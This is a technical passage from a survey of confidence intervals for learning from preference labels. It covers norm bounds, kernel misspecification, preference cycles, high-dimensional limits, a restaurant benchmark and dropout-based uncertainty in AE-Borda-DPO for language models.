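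The 2025 method assumes instead that, given the data, the true norm and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. If so, the true norm is unlikely to exceed nearly all the others. With 1,000 random functions, the method sets B to roughly the 80th largest norm, which gives 99% confidence that B is at least the true norm with probability at least 90%. A nominal 99% interval then has a guaranteed level of only 0.90 × 0.99 ≈ 89%.

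In a test on 200 functions, B was too small for only two. But Tokmak and colleagues built the test functions in much the same way as the random ones, from copies of the kernel centred at random points, which favoured the assumption. They concede that the assumption imposes a prior and makes the method essentially Bayesian. Their experiments also used noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, whereas the noise in a preference label can have a standard deviation of 0.5. Functions that only have to fit such labels to within the noise could differ far more, and the estimate of B would depend more on how the analyst generates them.

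Csáji and Horváth (2025), in *Derandomizing Simultaneous Confidence Regions for Band-Limited Functions by Improved Norm Bounds*, obtain a guaranteed bound without a prior. They consider functions with no frequencies above a fixed limit, for which the squared norm is simply the integral of f². If inputs come from a known density h, the average of f(x_i)²/h(x_i) estimates this integral. Since labels are noisy, the method takes the largest average consistent with a confidence region for the values f(x_i), then adds a margin of

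ϱ√(log(1/α)/(2n)),

where α is the permitted failure probability of this step and ϱ is a known constant with f² ≤ ϱh everywhere. With 500 inputs and α = 0.1, the margin is 0.048ϱ. The user now has to supply ϱ and the frequency limit instead of B. These may be easier to judge for a radio signal, but it is hard to say what the highest frequency in people's opinions of restaurants would be.

For a finite list of m options, a norm bound B can be computed without such a judgement. Centred win rates lie between −½ and ½, so if the list's kernel matrix has smallest eigenvalue e, the norm of f on the list is at most ½√(m/e). This bound is 15.8 for 1,000 unrelated options and 50 for 100 paraphrases with pairwise similarity 0.99. With B = 50, however, the regression can hardly use one paraphrase's labels to learn about another.

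### Doing without B

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* proposes replacing B with a limit L on the function's slope and a limit E on the size of the noise. If y is observed at x, the function's value at x′ is then at least y − E − L·‖x − x′‖. Its algorithm, LoSBO, uses only this bound to decide what is safe, so the user can tune the multiplier without affecting safety. The bound is not useful for preference labels, because their noise can be almost as large as 1, and a win then shows only that the win rate is at least 1 − 1 = 0.

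Averaging the labels of nearby options does give a valid error bound. If the data are fixed in advance and the win rate changes by at most 0.1 within some distance of x, the average of 1,000 independent labels from that neighbourhood is within 0.1 + 0.043 of f_r(x) with 95% confidence. People can at least discuss whether a small edit could change the win rate by more than 0.1. Two answers that differ only by a missing "not" would break this assumption too, but anyone who reads them can see that.

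An analyst can also report how large B can get before a conclusion changes. Suppose two unrelated options have 1,000 labels each and estimated win rates of 0.60 and 0.50. With bias and noise kept separate and λ = 0.25, their intervals don't overlap until B exceeds about 13, because each option's own labels nearly determine its win rate. For the unjudged paraphrase, the conclusion depends almost entirely on B.

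### The norm of the win rate

Ridge regression on win rates requires a bound on the norm of f_r, while assumptions about preferences usually concern r. Mehta and colleagues assume that both norms are at most B. They note that this is stronger than the usual assumption, and that one bound is hard to derive from the other for a general link function.

The norm bound on the win rate f_r can fail for every B. With a linear kernel, r is linear, but the logistic function makes f_r S-shaped. On a continuous range of options, f_r is therefore not linear and lies outside the RKHS. Mehta and colleagues nevertheless give a version of their regret bound for the linear kernel. Matérn kernels are safer because, on a bounded domain, f_r belongs to the RKHS whenever r does. Applying a smooth function to r preserves the smoothness these kernels require, though the norm of f_r may still be larger than that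 of r.

Mehta and colleagues drew 1,000 random reward functions for each of six settings and estimated both norms to see which tends to be larger.

| Context dimensions | Action dimensions | Share with smaller norm for f_r | Average norm of r minus norm of f_r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16% | −6.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 89% | 5.1 |
| 1 | 3 | 100% | 21.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 100% | 21.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 100% | 38.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 19.6 |

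They conclude that the win rate generally has the smaller norm. But in the simplest setting, with one action dimension and no context, it had the smaller norm in only 16% of cases. A user who chose B based on what they know about r would therefore often set it too low in this setting, which is also where kernel regression works best.

The estimates can't settle the matter either way. For each function, the researchers drew 1,000 points, fitted a ridge regression to the function's values there and computed the norm of the fit. If the values are exact, the norm of the fit is at most the true norm, and comparing two such lower bounds doesn't show which true norm is larger. The method also returns a finite number when the true norm is infinite. The reward functions were sums of cosine waves, and no nonzero sum of this kind belongs to the RKHS of a squared exponential kernel, so their norms under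 that kernel are infinite. Under a Matérn kernel on a bounded domain, the norms are finite.

Two other effects may have shaped the table. The win rates were Monte Carlo averages, and with 1,000 points crowded onto a line, small random errors look like roughness, which could explain part of the exception. In 20 dimensions, random points in a unit cube are about 1.8 apart, so at a length-scale of 0.5 their similarity is only about 0.001. The estimated norm is then close to the square root of the sum of squared values, so it measures how large the function is rather than how smooth, and win rates can't exceed 1 whereas rewards can.

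### When the kernel is wrong

A wrong kernel does limited harm if some function in its RKHS is close to the true function. *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) assumes that a function with norm at most B lies within ε of the true function everywhere. In the linear example, if rewards are spread evenly over [−1, 1], the best straight line is within ε = 0.0035 of the S-shaped win rate. If they are spread over [−5, 5], ε is 0.018.

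The true function may have a norm far larger than B, or no finite norm. For many common kernels and any ε > 0, every continuous function on a bounded domain satisfies the assumption if B is large enough. An analyst can therefore choose a small B with a larger ε or a large B with a smaller ε.

The effect on the estimate follows from its weights. Each label's mean now differs from the approximating function by an error m_i of at most ε, which shifts the estimate at x by Σ z_i(x)m_i. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ‖z‖ · ε√n. Since ‖z‖ ≤ σ_n(x)/√λ, the shift is at most

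ε√(n/λ) · σ_n(x).

The multiplier therefore grows by ε√(n/λ), and the interval needs another ε because the approximating function may be off by up to ε at x. For ε = 0.01, n = 10,000 and λ = 0.25, the multiplier grows by 0.01 × 200 = 2. The half-width then grows by 2σ_n(x) + 0.01, where σ_n(x) is small in regions with many labels.

The bound is also often too pessimistic. The shift can never exceed ε Σ|z_i(x)|, and the analyst knows the weights z_i(x). The table compares this limit with the bound for 10,000 labels.

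| Data | σ_n(x) | 2σ_n(x) | ε Σ\|z_i(x)\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels on option x | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 labels on each of 1,000 unrelated options, including x | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Linear kernel, all labels at 0.1, estimate at x = 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the middle row, the general formula makes the interval 30 times wider than this source of error requires, because it allows mistakes about unrelated options to affect x. In the last row, the actual error is ten times ε, because the regression extrapolates a line to ten times the distance of its data. An interval with half-width βσ_n(x) + ε(1 + Σ|z_i(x)|) covers all three cases, and is also valid for adaptive data if β is the adaptive multiplier.

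Maran and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, study how much a kernel can amplify ε. For inputs drawn independently from one distribution, the factor is the Lebesgue constant, the most the regression can magnify a bounded error with unlimited data. If the kernel's eigenfunctions are bounded by 1, this constant is at most the square root of the effective dimension, a count of the patterns the data can distinguish from noise. They tighten this bound to the order of log(n/λ) for some kernels on one coordinate, and to log^(2d−1)(n/λ) for some product kernels on d coordinates.

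The conditions are restrictive because the eigenfunctions must behave like sine and cosine waves and the eigenvalues must not increase with frequency. Ordinary squared exponential and Matérn kernels don't automatically meet them on a bounded domain, though an analyst can replace one with a periodic version that is almost identical over the range of the data. The paper also constructs a kernel for which the square root is essentially unavoidable.

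For n = 10,000 and λ = 0.25, the logarithm is about 10.6. Its cube, which applies with two coordinates, is already about 1,190, while the square root of the effective dimension can't exceed 200. Ignoring constants, with several coordinates the new rate is an improvement only with far more data, so the sum of absolute weights is the better guide for a particular dataset.

A common mistake in choosing the kernel is misjudging its length-scale. With a squared exponential kernel, a length-scale that is too long can exclude the true function from the RKHS. If the length-scale is too short, the function stays in the RKHS, but its norm can increase. Halving the length-scale multiplies the norm by up to 2^(d/2) for d coordinates, which is about 1.4 for d = 1 and 65,536 for d = 32.

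When a system chooses its own comparisons, a wrong kernel adds a loss in every round. Bogunovic and Krause's algorithm that knows ε has extra regret of order εn√γ_n over n rounds, and they show that a loss of order εn is unavoidable in general. Maran and Szepesvári reduce the extra regret to order εn, up to logarithmic factors, under conditions that Matérn kernels meet. Their algorithm divides the options into regions and fits a separate regression in each, so an error in one region can't distort estimates in another. At ε = 0.01 and γ_n = 100, the extra loss per round falls from about 0.1 to 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

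That algorithm needs to know ε. Bogunovic and Krause also give one that doesn't, which measures and eliminates options in rounds, as MR-LPF does. Its intervals may be wrong, so it may discard the best option, but they prove that a nearly best one survives. This guarantee covers the final choice but doesn't provide a valid interval for any option's win rate.

### Choices that no reward function explains

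The confidence interval for a win rate doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model, so it allows any preference probabilities whose average over random opponents has bounded norm. A reward function is needed only to convert win rates into rewards or to predict the preference between two particular options.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. All three have a win rate of 50%, and ridge regression estimates this correctly. Logistic regression, with the same number of comparisons for each pair, assigns all three the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. After 100 comparisons per pair, its 95% credible interval for the probability that A beats B extends less than 10 points either side of 50%, so it excludes the true 70%. More data only make the interval narrower. The regression on pairs with a product kernel can represent these choices.

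When preferences form a cycle, duplicate answers can also change the ranking by win rate. If the pool contains eight copies of B along with A and C, A's win rate rises to 64% and C's falls to 36%, although nobody's preferences have changed. Under Bradley–Terry, extra copies would change the win rates but never their order. Language models often produce many near-copies of the same answer, so an analyst who suspects cycles should check whether the ranking stays the same when each group of near-copies counts once.

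### People who disagree

Pooled choices can violate the Bradley–Terry model even when every individual follows it. Suppose half the population assigns A a reward 4 higher than B, and B a reward 4 higher than C, while the other half is indifferent among all three. In the pooled labels, A beats B 74% of the time, and B beats C equally often. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these two pairs predicts that A beats C 89% of the time, but the true figure is 75%, because the indifferent half still chooses at random.

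The win rate is still well defined as the average of individual win rates, provided that the system draws labelers at random from the population of interest. But a high average can hide strong objections. Suppose that A's reward is 3 higher than B's for 60% of people and 10 lower for the other 40%. A beats B 57% of the time, although its average reward is 2.2 lower, because a reward gap of 10 affects the win rate hardly more than a gap of 5. It is debatable whether one person's reward units are comparable with another's, but people building a system that gives medical advice would want to know that 40% of users strongly prefer B.

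Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the pooled labels doesn't avoid this. If people compare every pair equally often and the fit has no penalty, each option's average fitted win probability equals its observed win rate. This average increases with the option's fitted reward, so the fitted rewards rank the options by observed win rate.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for unrecorded influences like these. If a study can record who gave each label, it can include the person's group in x, so that the regression estimates a win rate for each group. These estimates are less precise because each group has fewer labels. With 1,000 labels on one option, 400 of them from the minority, Hoeffding's inequality gives a half-width of 0.07 for the minority and 0.04 for the whole population.

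Correlated labels from the same person also invalidate the adaptive interval, because the next label's mean given the past is no longer f_r. Suppose half of all people choose the longer of two answers 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. The longer answer wins 50% of comparisons overall, but someone who has chosen it once will do so again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. A system can avoid this by drawing a new person for every label.

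With fixed data, the analyst can treat each person as the independent unit. One person's labels together contribute Σ z_i η_i to the error, where the sum runs over that person's labels. This contribution has mean zero if people are a random sample and their questions don't depend on who they are. It lies in an interval of width S_p, the sum of |z_i| over the labels of person p. By Hoeffding's lemma, the noise part of the half-width becomes

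½ √(Σ_p S_p²) · √(2 log(2/δ)),

with no assumption about how strongly a person's answers are related. For 1,000 labels on one option from 1,000 people, this gives 0.04. If 20 people supply 50 labels each, it gives 0.30, and collecting more labels from the same 20 people doesn't reduce it.

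## Why the intervals become too wide in high dimensions

Even when the norm bound, the kernel and the preference model are all correct, the intervals can be too wide to be useful if options have many coordinates. This is mainly because almost every option in a high-dimensional space is far from every labelled one, so labels hardly reduce σ_n at unlabelled options. Loose proofs also add to the width, and better algorithms avoid that part. The rest comes from a shortage of information, which only stronger assumptions or a shorter list of options can make up for.

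### Random options have no near neighbours

Suppose the options fill a cube with d coordinates and sides of length 1. Each coordinate adds 1/6 on average to the squared distance between two random options, so a typical squared distance is d/6. With a squared exponential kernel of length-scale 0.5, options at that distance have similarity

exp(−(d/6)/(2 × 0.5²)) = exp(−d/3).

This is 0.72 for one coordinate, 0.04 for ten and 0.00002 for 32. Distances between points also become more alike relative to their average. Their standard deviation stays near 0.24 for every d, while the average grows like √d and reaches 2.3 at d = 32, so hardly any pair is close.

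With one coordinate, three well-placed labels are enough for every option in the cube to have similarity at least 0.9 to a labelled option. With 32 coordinates, this takes more than 6 × 10^25 labels, because the options that similar to any one labelled option fill at most 1.5 × 10^(−26) of the cube's volume.

The effect on σ_n follows from its formula. No eigenvalue of (K_n + λI)⁻¹ exceeds 1/λ, so when k(x, x) = 1,

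σ_n²(x) ≥ 1 − (1/λ) Σ k(x, x_i)².

At d = 32, the squared similarity of two random options averages 5.3 × 10^(−7). With λ = 0.25 and 10,000 labels on random options, σ_n² at another random option is therefore at least 0.98 on average. With B = 1, the fixed-data interval for that option's win rate has a half-width of about 3.7 both before any labels are collected and after all 10,000.

Adaptive data make the intervals even wider. These 10,000 options are almost unrelated, so each label adds nearly the maximum of 0.8 to the information gain. The total is about 8,000, which gives an adaptive multiplier of 128.

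### How fast the information gain grows

The linear kernel's rate, d log n, stays modest even in high dimensions. For Matérn kernels, *Maximum effective dimension and information gain* (Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov, 2026) proves that the familiar rate n^(d/(2ν+d)) is exact up to constant factors. For the squared exponential kernel, the exact rate is (log n)^(d+1)/(log log n)^d. An earlier derivation assumed that a kernel's eigenfunctions share an upper bound, but as far as Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov know, nobody has verified this assumption for either kernel.

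Their argument shows how the dimension enters. Place a grid with M steps per coordinate on the cube, which takes about M^d points. Under a Matérn kernel, a function with norm 1 that is zero at every grid point can reach at most about M^(−ν) anywhere else. Labels can then distinguish no more than about

M^d + (n/λ)M^(−2ν)

patterns from noise. The first term counts what the grid captures and the second limits what it misses. The two are equal when M = (n/λ)^(1/(2ν+d)), and the count is then of order (n/λ)^(d/(2ν+d)).

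Powers of log n can be large. With ten coordinates and a million labels, the older formula for the squared exponential kernel, (log n)^(d+1), gives 3.5 × 10^12, and the sharper one gives about 2 × 10^8. Both are useless at this sample size, because with λ = 0.25 the information gain of a million labels can't exceed about 805,000. The older formula drops below n only after about 5 × 10^17 labels, and the sharper one after about 10 billion.

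For Matérn kernels, the exponent itself approaches 1. The table uses ν = 5/2 and ignores constants and logarithms. The last column gives the factor by which the number of comparisons must grow to halve the average loss under the better of the two regret bounds.

| Coordinates | γ_T | Bound γ_T√T | Bound √(γ_T T) | Factor to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^0.17 | T^0.67 | T^0.58 | 5 |
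| 5 | T^0.50 | T | T^0.75 | 16 |
| 10 | T^0.67 | T^1.17 | T^0.83 | 64 |
| 32 | T^0.86 | T^1.36 | T^0.93 | 28,500 |

The bound γ_T√T, which comes from the adaptive multiplier, is vacuous once d reaches 2ν. The bound √(γ_T T) always grows more slowly than T, but at d = 32 the difference is too small to matter in practice.

### Loose analysis and real difficulty

The gap between those two bounds comes from the analysis and the choice of algorithm. In 2010, GP-UCB had a bound of γ_T√T. In 2013, Valko and colleagues reached √(γ_T T) with a different algorithm. Several other algorithms have reached it since, including some that, like MR-LPF, work in rounds. Takeno and colleagues' thinning method brings rules like GP-UCB close to the best possible rate, but it doesn't work on preference labels.

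No algorithm can improve much on a worst-case regret of order √(γ_T T). Ma and Scarlett (2026), in *A General Ω̃(√(Tγ_T)) Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits*, proved that for every non-constant continuous kernel on a closed and bounded set of options, the worst-case regret of any algorithm is at least of order √(γ_T T/log T). Earlier lower bounds covered particular kernels one at a time. For Matérn kernels with ν below 2, they found that the best achievable worst-case regret is of order √(γ_T T), with no logarithmic factor.

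The theorem determines the rate, but its constant is too small to give much information about the loss in a particular study. With 32 coordinates, 10,000 rounds, B = 1 and noise with standard deviation ½, it guarantees a loss of at least about 0.006 per round on the hardest function, while √(γ_T T)/T is about 0.9. This leaves a wide range of possible losses between the two values at this sample size.

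An older result translates more directly into sample sizes. Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher (2017), in *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, consider functions that are nearly flat except for one bump of height 2ε. To return an option within ε of the best, a learner has to find the bump. A narrower bump has a larger norm, about ε/w^ν for width w under a Matérn kernel, so the norm bound allows widths down to about (ε/B)^(1/ν). The bump can then sit in about (B/ε)^(d/ν) separate places. Checking one place takes about 1/ε² noisy scores, which gives a total of

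(1/ε²) · (B/ε)^(d/ν).

For the squared exponential kernel, narrow bumps have much larger norms, and the corresponding lower bound is (1/ε²)(log(B/ε))^(d/2). The table gives the values of both formulas, without their constants, for B = 1, ε = 0.1 and ν = 5/2.

| Coordinates | Matérn | Squared exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 150 |
| 10 | 1 million | 6,500 |
| 32 | 6 × 10^14 | 6 × 10^7 |

At d = 32, doubling B multiplies the Matérn figure by about 7,000. The figures are only a guide, because the theorem is stated for fixed d and its hidden constants may depend on d.

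A direct count for the squared exponential kernel with length-scale 0.5 avoids the hidden constants. The cube with 32 coordinates contains a set of at least 5 × 10^12 options whose pairwise similarities are all at most ½. A function with a norm of only 0.2 can raise the win rate by 0.2 at any one of them. It raises the win rate by only about 0.000005 at a typical option elsewhere, so a system gets almost no information about the peak until it asks about an option fairly close to it.

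Replacing kernel regression with another estimator doesn't help in the worst case. *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (Lee and Javidi, 2025) shows that algorithms that fit polynomials to nearby data and ignore distant data reach the best possible rate for every Matérn kernel. The difficulty therefore comes from the set of functions that the norm bound allows, and an analyst can reduce the difficulty only by ruling out some of those functions.

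### What ridge regression can still learn on average

A peak that is undetectable from almost all options also adds almost nothing to the average error. The peak of height 0.2 adds about 2 × 10^(−8) to the mean squared error over random options. A regression can therefore predict well on average while its intervals, which must hold at every option, remain wide.

*Extending to Product Kernels* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calculates the average error when the number of labels grows like a power of d. It covers products of one kernel per coordinate, including the squared exponential kernel on normally distributed inputs with a length-scale that grows like √d.

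The eigenvalues of these kernels fall in steps. One nearly constant pattern has an eigenvalue of order 1, about d roughly linear patterns have eigenvalues of order 1/d, about d² roughly quadratic patterns have eigenvalues of order 1/d², and so on. Ridge regression keeps a fraction of about e/(e + λ/n) of a pattern with eigenvalue e, so it learns the simple patterns first as n grows.

For a function with bounded norm, the best λ grows like √n. The linear patterns then survive once 1/d exceeds 1/√n, which means n > d², and the quadratic ones once n > d⁴. The average error falls in some ranges of n and stays put in others:

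| Labels | Mean squared error | Range for d = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to d | 1/n | Up to 32 |
| d to d² | 1/d | 32 to 1,024 |
| d² to d³ | d/n | 1,024 to 33,000 |
| d³ to d⁴ | 1/d² | 33,000 to 1 million |

With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, the first plateau runs from about 4,000 labels to 17 million. A constant prediction would do about as well as an estimate with an error of 1/4,096 on this plateau, because the norm bound keeps the mean square of the function's non-constant part at or below about B²/d.

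When a function has a strong linear trend, its norm grows with d, and ridge regression can learn the trend sooner, in the extreme case once n exceeds d. But the more complicated patterns it misses can also be larger. Zhou and colleagues prove that for functions with bounded norm, and for rougher ones, no other method has an essentially better rate, so the plateaus aren't a flaw of ridge regression. For smoother functions, ridge regression is worse than the best possible method over some ranges of n. All these results describe average error as d grows and don't give an interval for any single option.

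### Longer length-scales

A length-scale of 0.5 √d, which is 2.83 at d = 32, keeps the typical similarity at exp(−1/3) ≈ 0.72 for every d. Researchers in Bayesian optimisation, which usually uses a Gaussian process to search for the best option, have found that this kind of scaling makes a large difference in practice.

*Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) changed only the length-scale prior, making it favour longer length-scales as d grows. With this change, standard Bayesian optimization clearly outperformed specialised algorithms on several real-world problems. *BO-Arena* (2026) calls this arguably the simplest solution so far and notes that the algorithm is otherwise almost identical to the field's original one.

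One reason for the earlier failures was numerical. Software usually fits the length-scale by gradient ascent on the likelihood. If it starts from a short length-scale, all similarities are practically zero and stay that way under small changes to the length-scale, so the likelihood has almost no gradient. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) reports a case in which 500 gradient steps could move the length-scale by at most 0.00006. A prior that favours long length-scales adds a gradient towards longer values.

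*We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) takes the idea further by using linear functions, the smoothest non-constant choice, because length-scales that grow faster than √d would eventually leave only constant functions. With a modified linear kernel, the method performs about as well as the most sophisticated alternatives. This suggests that many benchmark problems need much less flexibility than the usual kernels provide.

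The longer length-scale also narrows the intervals. For random options in the 32-dimensional cube, it reduces σ_n at a new option to about 0.21 after 1,000 labels and 0.12 after 10,000. The fixed-data half-width for one option falls from 3.7 to about 0.8 and 0.46, respectively. The information gain of the 10,000 labels drops from 8,000 to under 600, and the adaptive multiplier drops from 128 to at most 36. The intervals are still wide, but more labels now make them narrower.

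A longer length-scale requires a stronger assumption. Suppose that leaving out a "not" moves an answer's embedding by 0.5 and lowers its win rate by 0.65. With the short length-scale, a function with norm 0.73 can change this much, but with the long one the norm must be at least 3.7. Keeping B = 1 with the long length-scale therefore assumes that no such answer exists. The experiments above measure search success, so they don't show whether intervals with long length-scales contain the true values.

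### Fewer dimensions, additive rewards and single directions

Options sometimes vary in fewer dimensions than their embeddings have. If all embeddings lie on a flat sheet with q dimensions, a Matérn kernel on the sheet is an ordinary Matérn kernel with the same ν, and γ_n grows like n^(q/(2ν+q)). An analyst can compute σ_n at the options of interest without knowing q or collecting any labels. If σ_n stays near 1, the planned questions won't inform those estimates.

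The function may also be a sum of simpler ones, such as one function per coordinate. A grid for 32 separate coordinates needs only 32M points instead of M^32, so the total information gain is the sum of the gains for each coordinate. Rolland and colleagues extended such additive models to overlapping groups of coordinates, which allows interactions within a group. The table shows the growth rates at a million labels for 32 coordinates and ν = 5/2, ignoring constants.

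| Assumed structure | Growth of γ_n | At a million labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | n^(32/37) | 155,000 |
| One function per coordinate | 32 n^(1/6) | 320 |
| One function per pair | 496 n^(2/7) | 26,000 |
| One function per triple | 4,960 n^(3/8) | 880,000 |

Allowing all interactions between three coordinates already uses up the benefit at this sample size.

Additive models suit the settings of a machine better than text embeddings, whose axes are largely arbitrary. Rotating those axes leaves all distances unchanged but can make an additive function non-additive. In ridge regression on win rates, the link function also generally makes the win rate non-additive even when the reward is additive. Logistic regression on reward differences avoids the problem with the link function.

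A single-index model assumes that the reward depends on x only through one weighted sum, r(x) = g(b·x), where the direction b and the function g are both unknown. When all options face the same pool of opponents, the link function preserves this structure, because the win rate depends on x only through r(x) and therefore only through b·x. Linear rewards are a special case, with a win rate that is an S-shaped function of b·x.

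*Kernel Single-Index Bandits* (Arya, Bhattacharjee and Sriperumbudur, 2026) uses this structure for a problem with finitely many actions, each with its own direction b and function of the context. The method first estimates b with Stein's identity. If contexts X have density p and S(x) = −∇ log p(x), the average of Y·S(X) is proportional to b, where Y is the observed reward. For standard normal contexts, S(x) = x, so the method averages each context multiplied by its reward. Kernel ridge regression then only has to fit a function of one coordinate.

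For centred preference labels in this normal case, the error in the estimated direction is about 2.5√(d/n) if the win rate has an average slope of 0.2 along b. With 32 coordinates, 10,000 labels give an error of 0.14, or about 8 degrees. With 4,096 coordinates, the same accuracy takes 1.3 million labels. That is expensive, but the number of labels needed grows only in proportion to d.

Arya and colleagues obtain confidence intervals for adaptive data and, under extra conditions, regret of order √T. Their intervals are valid only in the limit of many observations. The method also requires S to be known, and it fails if the average slope is zero, as when people prefer a middle value to both extremes. They also assume that the noise has the same variance in every context, but the variance of a preference label depends on the win rate.

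### Short lists of options

The worst-case bounds need room to hide a peak, and a short list has little. Ma and Scarlett show that for K options

γ_n ≤ (K/2) log(1 + n/(Kλ)),

whatever the kernel and however many coordinates each option has. For 275 options and λ = 0.25, the limit is 468 at 2,000 labels and about 1,320 at a million. High dimension can at worst make the options unrelated, in which case the system has to learn about each one from its own labels.

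This only helps if people judge the options on the list. Suppose a system has to pick one of 16 new answers written by a language model. The union bound covers just 16 options, so the multiplier is small, but none of the answers has a label. If none is similar to a labelled answer, σ_n is close to 1 for all 16 and the intervals don't separate them.

### The restaurant test

The restaurant data of Pásztor and colleagues, taken from Yelp reviews, have 32 coordinates. After 2,000 comparisons, MaxMinLCB had a total regret of 175 out of a possible 1,000, compared with 199 for MultiSBM and 409 for MaxInP. These results seem at first to conflict with a bound that requires 6 × 10^14 observations at d = 32.

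The bound applies to a search over the whole 32-dimensional cube, but the test has only 275 restaurants. In 2,000 comparisons, each restaurant can appear 14 or 15 times on average, so an algorithm could learn a good deal about every one without using the similarity between restaurants. The algorithms of Pásztor and colleagues also chose pairs by searching the whole list, which is impossible for all the points of the cube.

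Kayal and colleagues repeated the test with their own implementation, and their settings suggest that similarity had little effect. They used a squared exponential kernel with length-scale 0.1. If the embeddings have length 1, as OpenAI's normally do, this kernel treats two restaurants as almost unrelated unless their embeddings are nearly identical. The kernel similarity is 0.37 when the cosine between the embeddings is 0.99, and 0.007 when the cosine is 0.95.

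The rewards were probably also easier than the worst case. They came from users' ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, and the experiments simulated the preference labels from them. With only five possible ratings, a user who has reviewed at least 90 restaurants is likely to have several tied for the highest rating, and the search can succeed by finding any of them. The 2,563 reviews cover at most 47% of the possible pairings of 20 users with 275 restaurants, and collaborative filtering, which predicts missing ratings from patterns in the known ones, filled in the rest.

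Finally, good choices didn't require valid intervals. Kayal and colleagues tried five multipliers and selected 0.1 for MR-LPF and 2 for MaxMinLCB. For rewards in [−3, 3] and their λ of 0.05, the theorem behind MR-LPF requires a multiplier of at least 31 in the first round, even for a single pair. A multiplier of 0.1 gives a win-probability interval of ±0.14 for two unrelated restaurants that nobody has compared, whereas the theorem's multiplier would give ±44.

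Guaranteed intervals would need far more data, even on this short list. If the restaurants are unrelated and the data is fixed in advance, ridge regression on win rates with B = 1 needs about 176 labels per restaurant to guarantee a half-width of 0.2 for all of them at once. That is about 48,000 labels in total, or 24 times as many as the test used to find good restaurants.

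## Uncertainty estimates for language-model rewards

A language model can write an unlimited number of answers, so there is no short list like the 275 restaurants to fall back on. Mehta and colleagues prove their guarantee for kernel ridge regression but don't use it for language models. They give three reasons:

- Random opponents are useless, because anyone can tell a random sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from real language.
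- Neural networks train on batches, so labelling one comparison at a time would be very inefficient.
- Methods for estimating uncertainty are more limited for models of text than for kernels, partly because large models leave little memory to spare.

Only the last reason is a serious obstacle to kernel regression. A better source of opponents removes the first. Batches even suit a kernel method, since the system can fill a batch using σ_n alone, as MR-LPF does within each round. The third reason is harder to overcome because training a reward model usually changes every layer of the network, and with it the similarity between any two answers. Mehta and colleagues therefore called it unrealistic, in their workshop paper, to assume that rewards are linear in a known set of features.

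### Dropout in place of σ_n

Their replacement, AE-Borda-DPO, builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. The trained model implies a reward for answer a to question c:

r(c, a) = τ log(π_θ(a | c)/π_0(a | c)) + a constant for c.

Here π_θ is the model in training, π_0 is the fine-tuned model it started from, and τ is a weight set to 0.1. If training makes an answer 100 times as likely, its reward rises by 0.46, enough to win 61% of comparisons with an answer whose probability hasn't changed. The constant cancels in comparisons.

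Uncertainty comes from dropout, which switches off a random 5% of the units in one layer. Networks normally use dropout only during training. Mehta and colleagues also leave it on afterwards and run the model several times, and the standard deviation of the log-probabilities across runs replaces σ_n. Each step of the algorithm then works as follows:

1. Draw 96 questions. For each one, sample some answers from the current model and some opponents from π_0.
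2. Use dropout to compute an interval for each answer's win rate against those opponents.
3. Keep the 32 questions with the largest difference between the highest upper end and the highest lower end, the criterion that AE-Borda uses.
4. For each of these questions, compare the answer that has the highest upper end with a randomly chosen opponent, and train the model on the 32 labels.

The printed formula for the standard deviation omits the subtraction of the mean, so an implementation needs to add it. Without it, a token with a log-probability of −3 in every run would get a deviation of about 3 instead of 0.

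The method also has to combine the uncertainty of many tokens. A formula in the appendix adds their standard deviations, which is cautious but makes long answers look very uncertain. With the experiments' multiplier of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.05 per token, the half-width of the reward interval is 0.4 for 20 tokens and 4 for 200. If the tokens' errors were independent, it would be only 0.28 for 200 tokens. The selection rule may therefore favour questions with long answers whether or not their labels are informative.

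### What remains of the guarantee

The opponents still come from a fixed source, so each label's mean is the win rate against π_0, with noise constant R = ½. But the algorithm picks questions and answers using the same sampled opponents from which it later draws the final opponent, which therefore isn't independent of the choice. Drawing a new opponent after the selection would fix this.

The interval loses its proof, because dropout measures something different from σ_n. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum w·z of features z, and dropout removes each feature with probability p and divides the rest by 1 − p. The variance across runs is

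p/(1 − p) · Σ w_i² z_i².

This formula doesn't include the number of labels. As labels accumulate, the weights converge and the variance approaches a positive value, whereas σ_n² for a repeatedly labelled option falls towards zero. If the weights start at zero, the variance is zero before the first label, when the uncertainty should be greatest. Because the variance isn't linked to the data, the information gain no longer limits the total uncertainty, and no known multiplier makes the interval valid.

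Two other steps of the proof fail. The algorithm searches 96 questions and a few sampled answers instead of all of them, so it can't bound the shortfall in the worst context. It also returns the trained model instead of the answer with the highest lower confidence bound.

Mehta and colleagues concede that AE-DPO, a variant that selects questions by the interval for the reward, loses the guarantee. They add that, given known convergence rates for kernel approximations of neural networks, they aren't giving up strong guarantees, but they don't prove this for either algorithm.

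### The first experiments

The experiments compared AE-Borda-DPO with DPO on randomly chosen questions in eight combinations of model and dataset. GPT-2 was trained on all four datasets, and Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B on two each. The datasets were Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless conversations, Reddit posts from Stanford Human Preferences, requests for haikus, and questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training labels, and GPT-4o judged the trained models' answers against those from π_0, with each pair shown in both orders.

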